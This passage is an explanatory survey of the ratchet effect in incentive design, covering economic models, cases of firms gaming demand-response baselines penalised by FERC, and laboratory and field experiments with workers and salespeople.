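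Even a binding contract may not be enough if both sides can agree to change it. Suppose the second casting is worth 6 roubles instead of 4. The ministry would still order only one from inefficient workshops, because paying 10 for two would also attract the efficient ones and give them a rent of 6. After the first year, the ministry knows which workshops are inefficient, and both sides would gain from a second casting at a price between 5 and 6. But if efficient workshops expect this change, they have more reason to pretend to be inefficient in the first year. Full commitment therefore has to rule out even changes that both sides want at the time. *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* describes the same problem between an insurer and a firm, where a later change that benefits both can weaken the original incentives.

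Piecework has the same problem. An employer might try to overcome workers' fear of a rate cut by paying a very high rate at the start, and the economist Edward Lazear argued in 1986 that such strong incentives could work. According to Bhaskar, Gibbons (1986) showed in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes* that Lazear's argument depends on an unstated assumption of long-term commitment. Gibbons found that if neither the firm nor the worker can commit to future behaviour, no pay scheme will stop the worker from restricting output. In the model of Freixas and colleagues, by contrast, the planner can sometimes tell two types of firm apart by paying them enough.

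### When nobody yet knows how hard the job is

In all these models, the agent knows something from the start that the principal doesn't, but Bhaskar showed that the ratchet effect doesn't require this. In his case of the newly installed machinery, the worker starts out knowing no more than the employer. But the worker knows how hard he tried, which gives him an advantage once the first results are in.

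Suppose a job is equally likely to be easy or hard. On an easy job, a worker succeeds 80% of the time if he tries and 50% if he doesn't. On a hard job, the figures are 50% and 20%. Now suppose the worker doesn't try, but the employer assumes he did. If he fails, the employer puts the chance that the job is easy at 29%, while the worker puts it at 38% because he knows the failure was partly his own doing. If he succeeds, the employer's estimate is 62% and his own is 71%. Either way, he ends up more optimistic about the job than the employer.

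In the second period, the employer offers terms that are just good enough for a worker who shares its view of how hard the job is. A worker who slacked in the first period expects to do better than that, so he earns a rent. To stop him from slacking, the employer must offer a larger reward for success in the first period. But this reward also tempts him to work harder than the employer wants, because he earns more now and can quit if the employer then decides that the job is easy and offers poor terms.

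Bhaskar concluded that the employer can't get the worker to choose any effort level between the minimum and the maximum. Suppose the employer wants an effort of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each unit of effort below 5 improves the worker's prospects next year by 2 roubles. To stop him from doing less, the last unit of effort must earn him at least 2 roubles more than it costs him. But then one more unit would also bring him a profit of about 2 roubles, and it wouldn't hurt him next year because he can quit. So any reward that stops him from doing less than 5 leads him to do more. The employer can get an effort of 0 or 10 because the worker can't do less than 0 or more than 10, which leaves only one kind of change to prevent.

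The result depends on several assumptions. The worker can vary his effort by small amounts and is free to quit, and the employer can't commit to later terms. The employer also has all the bargaining power and pays the worker only just enough to keep him, while his prospects elsewhere don't depend on what they learn about the job. If the worker instead earns well above his next-best option, he won't quit as soon as the terms get a little worse, so he loses out later if he works too hard now, and intermediate effort becomes possible. Intermediate effort is also possible if the employer doesn't know how good the worker's other options will be, though Bhaskar notes that this uncertainty must be fairly large. Many workers earn well above their next-best option, so the complete breakdown of incentives is an extreme case.

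Looking ahead can even make the worker try harder. In a 2014 version of the paper, Bhaskar calculated three examples with a minimum wage, measuring effort from 0 to 1. Concern for the future reduced effort in two of them, from 0.76 to 0.69 and from 0.55 to 0.48, but raised it in the third, from 0.63 to 0.81. In that example, effort made more difference on an easy job, so the worker wanted the employer to think the job was easy and offer a larger bonus for success.

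### When good results raise later pay

Many employees want to look as capable as possible. Bengt Holmström explained why in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999, first circulated in 1982). In his model, nobody knows how able a manager is, including the manager, and employers judge him by his results. They give him no bonus contract and pay him what they expect him to produce. He has a reason to work hard now because a good result raises their opinion of him, and therefore his later wage. Economists call this motive career concerns. It can also distort decisions, since what improves a manager's reputation isn't always what makes money for the firm. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in the paper and found that the main results still held.

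Laffont and Tirole remark that Holmström's agent tries to prove he is efficient, while theirs may try to prove he is inefficient. One reason is that Holmström's agent, a manager, could work for other employers. In the example of the castings, suppose a second ministry would pay 5 roubles a casting to a workshop with proven low costs, because it could trust such a workshop with larger orders. The first ministry could no longer cut the price to 2 roubles, and an efficient workshop would lose nothing by revealing its low costs. If the second ministry would pay 6 roubles, the workshop would want everyone to know how efficient it was. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers.

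Competition between employers helps only if an agent's good results make him worth more to other employers. Bhaskar cites a 1992 result by Kanemoto and MacLeod that the ratchet effect disappears if the hidden information concerns the worker's ability rather than the job. Another employer will pay more for an able machinist, but not for one who has learned that a particular machine at his old factory is easy to run. A salesperson's good quarter can be evidence of her ability, her district, or both. Rivals may offer her more if they think she sells well, but if the explanation is a district full of eager customers, her employer can raise her quota and she has no better offer to go to. Whether she holds back depends on which explanation she expects people to believe and on how easily she can move to another employer, an option the Soviet manager lacked because there was no rival planner to work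 for.

### What a published formula changes

A principal can publish a formula for revising targets and promise to follow it. The principal then gives up the freedom to choose the best target after seeing each result, and that freedom causes the ratchet effect in the models of Freixas and colleagues and of Laffont and Tirole. Under the formula, the principal can't raise a manager's target after a good year by more than the formula allows, or act on a suspicion that the manager is holding back.

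But the formula itself can take away the reward for a good result. Suppose the ministry promises to close a share λ of the gap between its price and the cost that a workshop reveals. If λ is 0.5 and a workshop reveals a cost of 2, the price falls from 5 to 3.50 next year. The workshop loses 1.50, worth 1.35 today, which is half of what it would lose if the ministry were free to set any price. If λ is 1, the price falls to 2 and the workshop loses 2.70 in today's terms, the same as if the ministry had promised nothing. It loses nothing only if λ is 0. If the relationship lasts longer, the losses in later years add up as they did in Weitzman's model.

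The ministry may still have good reason not to choose zero. According to Freixas and colleagues, Holmström showed in 1979 that a principal who can commit does better with a procedure for revising targets than with a fixed scheme, despite the ratchet effect. But the commitment holds only if the principal is willing to leave the formula alone after seeing how low the costs are.

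## Manipulating the measured level

A manager who wants a low target next year can lower his measured output without holding back steel production all year. If his works can make 1,100 tonnes, he can make all of it, keep 80 tonnes in the yard and report them in January. He can also leave the 80 tonnes out of the accounts for good and sell them privately. If he knows that the planners judge his furnaces by their output in March, he can run them slowly that month and at full speed for the rest of the year. These methods may do less harm than holding back all year, because steel in the yard reaches its buyer a few weeks late and a slow March reduces output for only one month. They can also do more harm, because some agents spend money and materials purely to change the figure.

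### Moving results between periods

Under Weitzman's linear rule, a manager who never leaves his job gains nothing by reporting output late. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, an extra tonne earned him a net 1.82 roubles. If he reports that tonne a year later, the bonus and the increases in later targets are the same size but come a year later. The tonne is then worth 1.82 roubles next year, or 1.64 today, so he loses 0.18. In general, a year's delay loses him a share 1 − γ of the effective incentive. He would gain slightly by bringing output forward, for instance by counting January's first castings in December, because he would collect the bonus sooner.

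If he hides a tonne permanently, he loses the full 1.82 roubles. An unofficial buyer can therefore outbid the official bonus by offering 2 roubles. Under a fixed target, the buyer would have to offer more than 10.

A manager can gain by reporting some output late when the bonus has a threshold. Suppose a factory has a target of 10 units and the manager earns a fixed bonus of 20 for reaching it. He can make 11 units this year but expects to make only 9 next year. If he reports all 11, he earns 20 this year, but the target rises to 10.5 and he misses it next year. If he carries one unit over, he reports 10 in both years, the target stays at 10 and he earns 20 each year.

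A cap on the bonus has a similar effect. If the bonus stops growing at 12 units and the factory makes 13, the 13th unit adds nothing to this year's bonus and still raises the next target, so the manager may as well save it.

Managers can also benefit from delaying reported output under the one-way rule described earlier, in which a good year permanently raises the target. If the target is 10 and output is 11 in the first year, 9 in the second and 10 in every later year, the manager can carry one unit from the first year into the second. Reported output is then 10 every year, which avoids a lasting shortfall.

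A known leaving date has the same effect. If the steelworks manager retires at the end of next year, reporting an extra tonne now earns him 10 roubles but costs him 4.50 through next year's target, for a net 5.50. If he saves the tonne for his last year, it earns him 10 roubles, worth 9 today, and he leaves before the resulting higher target applies, so he gains 3.50 by waiting.

Luo, Wang and Li (2016), in *Incentive Mechanism Design Aiming at Deflated Performance Manipulation in Retail Firms*, modelled a shop manager with two years in the job. She decides how hard to work and how much of the first year's result to hold over to the second. She hides nothing in the second year, because no later target depends on it. If she hides part of the first year's result, she risks a penalty should headquarters find out. She also risks her reputation, because headquarters judges her talent by the reported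 result and adjusts her fixed pay accordingly.

Concern for her reputation restrains her less when results depend mostly on chance, because headquarters then learns little about her talent from one year's figures. Luo and colleagues conclude that some hiding is inevitable if business is volatile enough, and that a larger bonus may encourage it. In the steelworks example, doubling the bonus would double the gain from delay to 7 roubles a tonne.

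Managers can use accounting choices to delay profit without delaying any work. A manager who sets aside more than she needs to cover customers' unpaid bills lowers this year's profit, and the excess returns as profit in a later year when the customers pay. Accountants use the term "discretionary accruals" for the part of such adjustments that managers can choose. Andrew Leone and Steve Rock studied them in *Empirical Tests of Budget Ratcheting and Its Effect on Managers' Discretionary Accrual Choices* (2002), using records from the business units of one multinational company. They found that budgets rose more after a unit beat its budget than they fell after a unit missed it by the same amount, which is a milder form of the one-way rule. They also found signs that managers used accruals to lower their reported earnings. This evidence is indirect, because researchers have to estimate what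 a manager's accruals would have been without manipulation, and they may mistake caution for manipulation.

### When a high figure brings money

An agent wants its measured level to be high if a higher level brings it more money. Suppose a government department has a budget of 100, and next year's budget will equal what it spends this year. If it needs only 90 this year but may need 100 next year, its head has good reason to spend the other 10 on something of little use.

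Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017) that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the financial year as in an average week during the rest of the year. Information technology projects that began at the end of the year also received substantially lower quality ratings. These results are consistent with department heads spending to protect next year's budget, but they don't prove it. Most agencies lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the year, so they would have reason to hurry even if next year's budget were already fixed.

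Demand response programmes give electricity users a similar reason to raise their recorded use. In these programmes, a grid operator pays customers to use less power than usual when supplies are tight. The operator can't measure what a customer would have used without the payment, so it estimates this from use on earlier days. It pays for the difference between this estimate, called the baseline, and the customer's measured use.

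Suppose the baseline for a given hour is the customer's average use in that hour on ten earlier days. Power costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), and the operator pays $0.50 for each kWh of reduction. A customer who wastes one kWh in that hour on each of the ten days spends $1.00 and raises the baseline by one kWh. Each time the operator calls for a reduction, the customer stops wasting that power and collects $0.50. Two payments cover the $1.00, and each later payment is profit for as long as the baseline is calculated from those ten days.

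When the measuring period is longer, manipulating the measured level is worthwhile only after more events. It takes more than one event with a five-day period and more than four with a twenty-day period.

This kind of baseline can also discourage real savings. Suppose a shop has an old cooling unit that uses one kWh in the hour, and the owner switches it off during events. A new unit that used almost no power would save $0.10 on every ordinary day, but the shop would lose $0.50 at every event because its baseline would be lower. If there is more than one event for every five ordinary days, the owner is better off keeping the old unit. This is the ratchet effect again, since a lasting improvement lowers later rewards.

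### Two paper mills and a gas plant

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets, has penalised several companies for schemes of this kind. Two of them ran paper mills in Maine and took part in a New England programme that paid large users to draw less power from the grid. The grid operator set each customer's first baseline from its average grid use between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on five business days. It then updated the baseline from recent use, but excluded days on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut back. A customer whose offers were accepted every day could therefore keep its first baseline for months.

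The mill in Rumford normally made almost all its own power. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the company ran its generator 30 to 40 megawatts below normal during the five days in July 2007 and bought replacement power from the grid for $120,000. It then ran the generator as usual, and the drop in grid use counted as a reduction. The mill offered to cut back every working day, almost always at the lowest price the rules allowed, and the operator almost always accepted. In just over six months, New England customers paid $3.34 million for reductions that never happened. The mill received $2.84 million of this, about 24 times what it had spent to raise its baseline.

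The scheme came from a consultant. FERC reports that Rumford's senior managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and that the consultant and his firm told them it was proper.

The second mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, did the same thing on a smaller scale. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) describes how Lincoln turned its generator down by 3 megawatts shortly before 7 a.m. on each of the five days and turned it up again just after 6 p.m. The extra power cost about $10,000, and the mill later received $379,016. The payments stopped in February 2008, when the operator changed the rules and the lowest permitted offer rose from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour. At the higher price, the operator would accept fewer offers, so baselines would be updated to reflect actual use more often.

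FERC set penalties of $10 million for Rumford and $5 million for Lincoln, and ordered both to give back what they had received. Both companies went bankrupt. FERC accepted about $3.04 million in total from Rumford, only $200,000 more than the mill had gained. From Lincoln, it accepted claims in the bankruptcy, without knowing how much they would bring. Both mills admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) adds that FERC penalized the consulting firm $7.5 million and the consultant $1.25 million.

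A much larger case came from Indiana, where Linde runs a plant that draws up to 330 megawatts to separate air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. The grid operator calculated baselines from certain days in the previous 45, again normally leaving out days on which it had accepted an offer. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) found that Linde had worked out that the best schedule under this rule was seven days of high use, which would set the baseline for the next 38 days. Between December 2019 and February 2022, the plant ran high for an average of 6.5 days and then lower for an average of 41, while Linde collected payments for the difference. This is the same alternating pattern as in the earlier example of free effort, but with one high week in every seven instead of one high period in every two.

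At first, Linde only arranged its production to suit the baseline. From 2020 it also ran some equipment purely to use more electricity, and released the gases it had made back into the air. It agreed to give up $48.5 million and pay a penalty of $10.5 million, and the local utility that had sponsored its participation gave up another $7.7 million. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that Linde had broken the market's rules because it followed a schedule it had already made and never reduced its use in response to an accepted offer. They didn't accuse it of fraud. Linde and the utility neither admitted nor denied the staff's conclusion.

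FERC's findings are better evidence of deliberate manipulation than most statistics on the ratchet effect, because investigators established what the companies planned and what they paid to carry it out. The findings can't show how common such schemes are, since they cover only companies that investigators caught. According to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), FERC's enforcement office has also told energy traders that relying on AI is no defence against a charge of manipulation.

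Factories that sold carbon credits had an even stronger reason to create waste. Plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as a by-product. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, plants in some countries could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, and each tonne counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The credits could be worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas, so a plant could profit by making more of it. In *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF₆ Abatement Projects in Russia* (2015), Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or another industrial gas, SF₆. They found that every project raised its production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once extra gas could earn extra credits, so buyers were paying to destroy gas that might otherwise never have been made.

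### When the measure was already distorted

Many targets measure only part of the goal, as when a school judges a teacher by test scores. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) analyses what happens when an agent with such a target also expects good results to change her later terms.

Suppose a teacher can put effort into explaining the subject or into exam practice, and the school values a unit of each equally. A unit of practice raises the test score by one point, and a unit of explaining raises it by half a point. The school can pay a bonus only for the score, because no contract can specify how much pupils should understand. If each kind of effort becomes harder at the same rate as in the earlier steelworks example, the school would ideally like one unit of each. The best bonus it can offer is 1.2 per point, and the teacher responds with 1.2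 units of practice and 0.6 of explaining.

The school can still see roughly how much the pupils have learned, even if it can't put this in a contract. Suppose it expects more from the teacher after a good year, so each unit of either kind of effort reduces her later rewards by 0.2. At the old bonus, she would cut exam practice to 1.0 and explaining to 0.4. The school's best response is to raise the bonus to 1.44, which raises practice to 1.24 and explaining to 0.52. The teacher now does more exam practice and less explaining than she did before the ratchet.

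If the test measured learning perfectly and the teacher didn't mind risk, a higher bonus could cancel the ratchet completely. With a distorted test, a higher bonus restores some of the lost effort but directs too much effort towards the test. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that a stronger ratchet can therefore require a larger bonus, whereas models with an undistorted measure imply the reverse. A larger bonus also gives the teacher more reason to raise the score in ways that don't benefit the school, such as leaking the questions.

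A better measure usually helps, but not always. Suppose an employer also judges an employee's talent by the quality of her work, and she already gives quality too much attention in order to impress. Kaarbøe and Olsen show that the employer may then do better to pay for quantity alone than for a perfectly balanced measure, because the two biases partly cancel out. For a similar reason, a firm may promote people strictly on recorded results and ignore its managers' impressions. It will sometimes promote the wrong person, but its staff will have less reason to spend time on work that looks good and matters little.

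## How workers and managers respond in experiments and company records

Company records show how much people produced but not how much they could have produced, so an employer can rarely tell who is holding back. In a laboratory, economists can assign each participant a known capacity, or measure what people can do when they have no reason to hide it. In the field, they can compare the output of similar workers with and without a ratchet.

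### Laboratory experiments

In a two-period experiment that Ananish Chaudhuri published in 1998, one participant set an output quota and another, the agent, chose how much to produce. Most agents revealed in the first period whether they were highly productive. Cardella and Depew (2016) point out in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* that the participants who set the quotas seldom raised them after a high result. The agents therefore had little reason to hide their productivity, so their openness is weak evidence against the ratchet effect.

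In *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) had Chinese students and managers play a game between firms and planners, a situation the managers knew from their jobs. Participants with productive firms tended to produce less in the first period than would have paid best in that period alone, to avoid a harder target in the second. They learned to do this only gradually, and productive firms could always be told apart from the others to some extent. When payments were five times larger, more participants held back from the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers, rather than in neutral terms, led the managers to hold back more but made little difference to the students, perhaps because it reminded the managers of their work.

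In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, a worker chose high or low output, and a firm then set a high or low fee for the worker to pay. Without competition, many capable workers chose low output in the first period to avoid the high fee. Competition nearly eliminated this behaviour.

Participants in these three experiments picked an output level without doing any work. Cardella and Depew instead gave people at Texas Tech University a real task and paid them for each unit they completed over two periods. Some participants had a fixed piece rate, and their output showed how much people could produce. Others knew that their rate would fall in the second period if they produced too much in the first, and they produced significantly less.

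The result changed when the rate depended on a group's total output. Suppose four workers will each lose $4 if their total output is too high, and any one of them can prevent this by giving up $6 of earnings. The group would save $16, but the worker who held back would lose $6 to save $4, so each would rather leave it to someone else. Cardella and Depew found that groups restricted their output very little when members couldn't talk to each other. When members could talk before starting work, the restriction returned. This fits the accounts of American pieceworkers policing one another.

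Participants who held back in the first period were also less productive in the second, probably because they had practised less. Most models of the ratchet effect assume that an agent's capacity doesn't depend on how much they work. But if people learn by working, an employer may lose some of their future capacity as well as the output they withhold today.

### Tree planters who could raise their own pay

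In *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, Bellemare and Shearer (2014) report a field experiment at a tree-planting firm. The manager normally inspects a block of land, sets a higher piece rate if the ground is steep or rocky, and keeps that rate until the planters finish the block. On two blocks in June 2010, he told the planters he hadn't had time to inspect the land. They would start at 16 cents a tree, the rate they had earned on a similar block, and he would raise it if their average output over the first two or three days was lower than on that earlier block. The higher rate would also apply to the trees they had already planted. In fact, he had chosen the blocks because their conditions matched, and the planters didn't know they were in an experiment.

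Workers who look ahead have a reason to slow down here, because slow work brings better terms. They also have one in ordinary piecework, where working fast leads to worse terms.

After allowing for the weather and for differences between planters, Bellemare and Shearer found that output fell by 359 trees per planter per day, or 19%. On the smaller block, where 15 planters expected to work for five days, it fell by 266 trees, or 15%. On the larger one, where eight planters expected to work for ten days, it fell by 571 trees, or 31% of the 1,821 trees a day that the planters averaged on the matching block. Bellemare and Shearer report this fall as about 40% because they divide by a baseline from their statistical model.

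Planters gained more than they lost by holding back. The manager raised the rate by 4 cents, to 20 cents, though he hadn't said beforehand how large the increase would be. On the larger block, each planter gave up about $90 a day during the three-day trial. The raise then brought each planter about $50 in back pay for each trial day and about $66 a day over the remaining seven scheduled days.

The planters may have held back more on the larger block because they had more days to earn a higher rate. But the crew there was also smaller, so each planter had more influence on the average and the group could agree more easily on what to do. On the smaller block, almost all of the fall came on the second day, after the planters had been able to talk. Bellemare and Shearer think the planters were coordinating, as the groups in the Texas experiment did once they could communicate.

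The experiment was small and had no comparison crew working under the usual terms at the same time. On the larger block, output stayed 234 trees a day below its earlier level even after the raise, when the planters had nothing more to gain from working slowly. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that planters may have feared a sudden recovery would reveal that they had been holding back. But if the ground was harder to plant than the manager believed, the ratchet would account for only about 338 of the 571 trees, or 19% of normal output.

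Shearer later tested the opposite arrangement, in which planters started above the usual rate and expected a cut if they earned too much. Bojilov and colleagues estimated that effort fell by around 20% in the two experiments.

### Warehouse workers who overlooked the ratchet

A much larger experiment, reported in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023), found almost no effect. It took place at a firm whose warehouse staff collect products for online orders. The firm pays a bonus based on workers' speed relative to a target. Someone who handles 110 items an hour against a target of 100 gets credit for 1.1 productive hours for each hour worked. The bonus starts at a minimum number of productive hours and stops growing at a maximum.

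The researchers randomly divided 1,294 new employees into two groups. In their fourth to sixth weeks, everybody had the same fixed targets. One group knew that its targets would stay fixed for the following three weeks. Workers in the other group knew that their next targets would be the average of each person's own speed and the speed of experienced staff. The adjustment rate was thus 0.5, but the new target lasted only three weeks.

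The researchers estimated a discount factor of 0.913, below 1 because some workers would leave or work fewer hours in the later period. A worker near the average speed would therefore keep 1 − 0.5 × 0.913, or 54%, of the incentive to work fast. Workers who faced the ratchet were still only 0.1% slower than the others (95% confidence interval: 1.2% slower to 1.0% faster).

The workers did respond to money. When the firm first introduced the bonus, with fixed targets, comparable staff worked 10.5% faster. From this response, Abeler and colleagues estimated that workers who fully understood the ratchet would have slowed down by at least 5.5%. Fear of dismissal probably doesn't explain the difference, since the firm didn't dismiss people for being slow. It stepped in only when a worker was 30% slower than average, and then it provided more training.

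In a second trial, with 1,447 workers over ten months, the average speed of one randomly chosen group set the next month's targets for everyone. This group worked about 1.0% slower than the rest, and the gap grew only slightly over time. Abeler and colleagues conclude that most workers still hadn't understood the incentive after ten months. But one person can barely change the average of a large group, and the Texas experiment suggests that even people who understand a group target may do nothing about it. The first trial is better evidence that workers overlooked the ratchet, because each person's speed directly affected their own target.

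To find out whether the workers had understood the scheme, the researchers ran an online experiment with 430 staff from the same warehouse. Participants clicked a button as often as they could in periods of 90 seconds. In the complex version, the next target was the average of a worker's clicks and a random number close to 300. In the simple version, the target stayed at 300, but the researchers subtracted each worker's earnings in one period from their earnings in the next.

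Workers in the complex version made about 440 clicks in the periods that affected later pay, similar to workers with fixed targets. According to the researchers' model, a fully rational worker would have made no more than 397. In the simple version, workers made 337, close to the predicted 347. They didn't stop because many people click even without a reward, and a group that earned nothing for clicking still averaged about 350. When the researchers asked workers for the best strategy, 44% in the simple version mentioned a reason to go slower at first, compared with 19% in the complex one.

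The simple version also contained a stronger ratchet. It took back the whole reward for an early click, whereas the complex version took back only about half from someone working near the target. Some of the difference in clicks therefore has nothing to do with understanding. A later experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, separated the causes better. The researchers started with the simple version and made it more complicated one step at a time:

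| Version | Share who mentioned the ratchet |
|---|---|
| Early earnings reduce later earnings | 80% |
| The target also contains a random number | 71% |
| Early work raises the later target instead of reducing later earnings | 58% |
| The instructions describe the effect in productive minutes instead of money | 40% |

People held back less at each step. The last step changed only the description, so wording alone can hide a ratchet from some workers.

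### Who sees through it

Abeler and colleagues also gave the warehouse workers a cognitive reflection test, which has three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the complex version, workers who got at most one answer right essentially did not respond to the ratchet, while those who got two or three right did hold back. In the simple version, even low scorers responded, though high scorers responded more. In representative samples of the population, 64% of people get at most one answer right. Years of schooling made a difference only in the simple version. The researchers had also expected people to respond more if they were good at reasoning backwards from a later period or at considering several choices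 together, but neither ability had a systematic effect. Because only one of the three measures of ability predicted the response, the result could have been a coincidence, so the researchers repeated the test with the Mechanical Turk workers and again found that high scorers responded more.

Some of the people who held back online also appear to have done so in the warehouse. Abeler and colleagues linked the records of 154 workers who had taken part in both the ten-month trial and one of the online versions with a ratchet, and scored them on how strongly they had responded to the ratchet online. The warehouse ratchet reduced a worker's speed by about another 6.6% for each standard deviation increase in this score. A small average effect can therefore hide a minority who understand the scheme and respond strongly.

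People may also understand most of what a higher target would cost them and still hardly respond. The researchers estimated that Mechanical Turk workers in the complex version behaved as if they counted 85% of that cost, yet they reduced their clicks by only 13% as much as they would have with full understanding. The most profitable plan under this scheme was to do nothing in the first period and work against a very low target in the second. Someone who slightly underestimates the benefit of that plan may prefer to work normally in both periods, so a small gain in understanding could cause a sudden fall in output.

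Abeler and colleagues (2025) call incentives that workers overlook "opaque", and conclude that opacity improved efficiency in the warehouse because the firm got more work for its money. Workers would have been better off understanding the scheme if the firm had left it unchanged, but if they had all understood it, the firm might have set targets so high that nobody earned a bonus. The firm didn't let the researchers test a transparent scheme because it feared a large loss of output, though some of its managers had apparently not thought of the ratchet effect themselves.

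### Executives who find their next target easier

Research on executives gives another reason to doubt that the ratchet effect is universal. Many studies of company records begin by showing that targets rise after good results, and Matejka and colleagues found the same in nine annual surveys between 2011 and 2019. But their paper *The Ratchet Effect* uses a dynamic model to show that earlier tests can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists.

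A higher target isn't always harder to meet. Suppose a sales director wins a client who will place the same order every year. Her sales rise from 100 to 120, and the company raises her target from 100 to 110. She can expect to sell 120 again, beating the new target by 10 with no extra work. A researcher who looks only at the target might wrongly conclude that the company has punished her success.

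Matejka and colleagues examined how difficult managers found their targets. Managers who had done well tended to find their next target easier, whereas they should have found it more difficult if good performance led to harsher terms. The tendency was stronger where successful managers had more private information about future results and where long-term commitments were more credible, as the theory of commitment would suggest.

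These results are strong evidence against the idea that successful executives face ever harder targets, but weaker evidence on whether executives have a full incentive to perform. Under Weitzman's rule with λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the sales director would also find her next target easier, yet she would keep only 18% of the reward for an extra sale. When the company adjusts targets only partly, a lasting improvement makes the next target easier, while a temporary burst of effort makes it harder. If most good results in a survey come from lasting improvements, managers may report easier targets even though extra effort still makes later targets harder. Managers who have just had a good year may also feel more confident about any target.

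Companies often adjust targets only partly, and to different degrees for different managers. In the travel company that Aranda and colleagues studied, superiors also considered the results of comparable branches in the region. If a branch's target was already high by that standard, they raised it less after a good year and lowered it more after a bad one. Suppose superiors add 10% of the amount above target to the next target at such a branch, and 50% at a branch with an easy target. By the formula for the linear rule with γ = 0.9, the first branch's manager keeps 53% of the incentive and the second's only 18%, a difference that a single adjustment rate for the whole company would hide.

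Aranda and colleagues also cite work by Indjejikian and co-authors, later published in 2014, that found a similar difference between companies. Companies that performed well lowered their targets after a bad year but didn't raise them significantly after a good one. Poorly performing companies did the reverse. A manager at a successful company may therefore have little to fear from a good result, even if companies on average raise targets after good results.

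### Why the results differ

The tree planters slowed down when the manager stopped committing himself to a piece rate. The warehouse workers with fixed targets might also have held back if they had doubted the firm's promise, and comparing the two groups would not have revealed this. But the firm had kept to a similar system at another warehouse for several years, and workers in the online experiment had no reason for such doubt.

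The best evidence on competition comes from the laboratory. In the field, Allen and Lueck (1999) studied contracts between landowners and tenant farmers and found little sign of a ratchet effect. Bojilov and colleagues suggest that strong competition may explain this. The Chilean salespeople they studied, who did respond, worked for the country's largest drinks producer and had few comparable employers. Cardella and Depew suggest instead that the farming data may have lacked the variation needed to detect the effect.

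Much of the contrast between the two field settings may arise because the rule was easier for the planters to see. They heard that a low average would bring more money per tree. The warehouse workers had to work out that working faster now would raise their target later, which would reduce their credited hours and then their bonus. The online experiments support this explanation because they varied the rule while drawing participants from the same population.

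Experience may help people notice a ratchet, but the evidence is mixed. The Chilean salespeople had years to learn how their targets worked, and they responded immediately when the system changed, whatever their level of education. But planters who had been with the firm longer didn't hold back significantly more than newer ones, and long-serving warehouse workers were no more likely than newer colleagues to recognise the ratchet online.

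## Targets computed by formula or software

CCU, the Chilean drinks company, has about 600 salespeople. Since 2014, its central sales division has set monthly goals with a formula that the staff know and that is the same for everyone. According to Bojilov and colleagues, each person's goal in each product category is

0.25 × sales one month earlier + 0.15 × sales two months earlier + 0.10 × sales three months earlier + 0.50 × sales twelve months earlier

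The weights add up to one, so a salesperson eventually gives back the whole bonus on an extra sale. If she sells one more case of beer in March, her goal rises by 0.25 of a case in April, 0.15 in May, 0.10 in June and half a case the following March. With a linear bonus and a monthly discount factor of 0.99, she keeps about 6.5% of the bonus on the extra case in present value. If the whole weight fell on last month's sales, she would keep only 1%. Someone who expects to leave in six months keeps about half, because she will be gone before the largest increase.

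About 65% of a CCU salesperson's pay depends on performance, and four fifths of that depends on sales as a share of the goal. The actual commission starts at roughly 75% of the goal, follows an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line, and stops growing at 125%. Near the goal, where the curve is fairly straight, 6.5% is a reasonable approximation. Beyond 125%, an extra case earns the salesperson no more commission that month but still raises four later goals. The 6.5% figure covers only the bonus, and salespeople have other reasons to sell, such as keeping their jobs.

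### When the formula replaced the supervisors

Until August 2016, CCU's beer and soft drink divisions had their own sales forces in the large cities, and supervisors there set goals as they saw fit. CCU then moved these sales forces into the central division, where the formula applied. Bojilov and colleagues used records from 2015 to estimate how strongly each supervisor had ratcheted. When a salesperson beat her goal by 10%, supervisors raised her next goal by an extra 6.2% on average. For nine tenths of the supervisors, the extra increase was between 1.1% and 10%.

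The switch therefore helped salespeople with harsh supervisors more than those with lenient ones. The researchers followed about 320 salespeople from January 2016 to July 2017 and found that sales rose by about 19% more for each standard deviation of ratcheting a person had previously faced. Salespeople whose supervisors had ratcheted least became less productive.

Weitzman's formula helps explain why a rule that takes back the whole bonus could still be an improvement. With γ at 0.99, a salesperson whose supervisor carried 62% of the gap into the next goal would keep 1.6% of the incentive. CCU's formula leaves her 6.5%. A supervisor would have to carry over only about 14% of the gap to leave her that much, and most carried over far more. CCU's formula preserves more of the incentive because it waits a year longer to take back half of the bonus.

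The merger also changed other things, including logistics and people's tasks. To check whether these explained the result, Bojilov and colleagues looked at the staff who had already worked under the formula, and found no similar effect among them. The estimates also held up when the researchers allowed for how difficult supervisors had found the merger. The evidence from before August 2016 is weaker. People who moved to a harsher supervisor should have sold less, and the main estimates were in that direction but were not statistically significant. Few people had changed supervisor, so there was little data.

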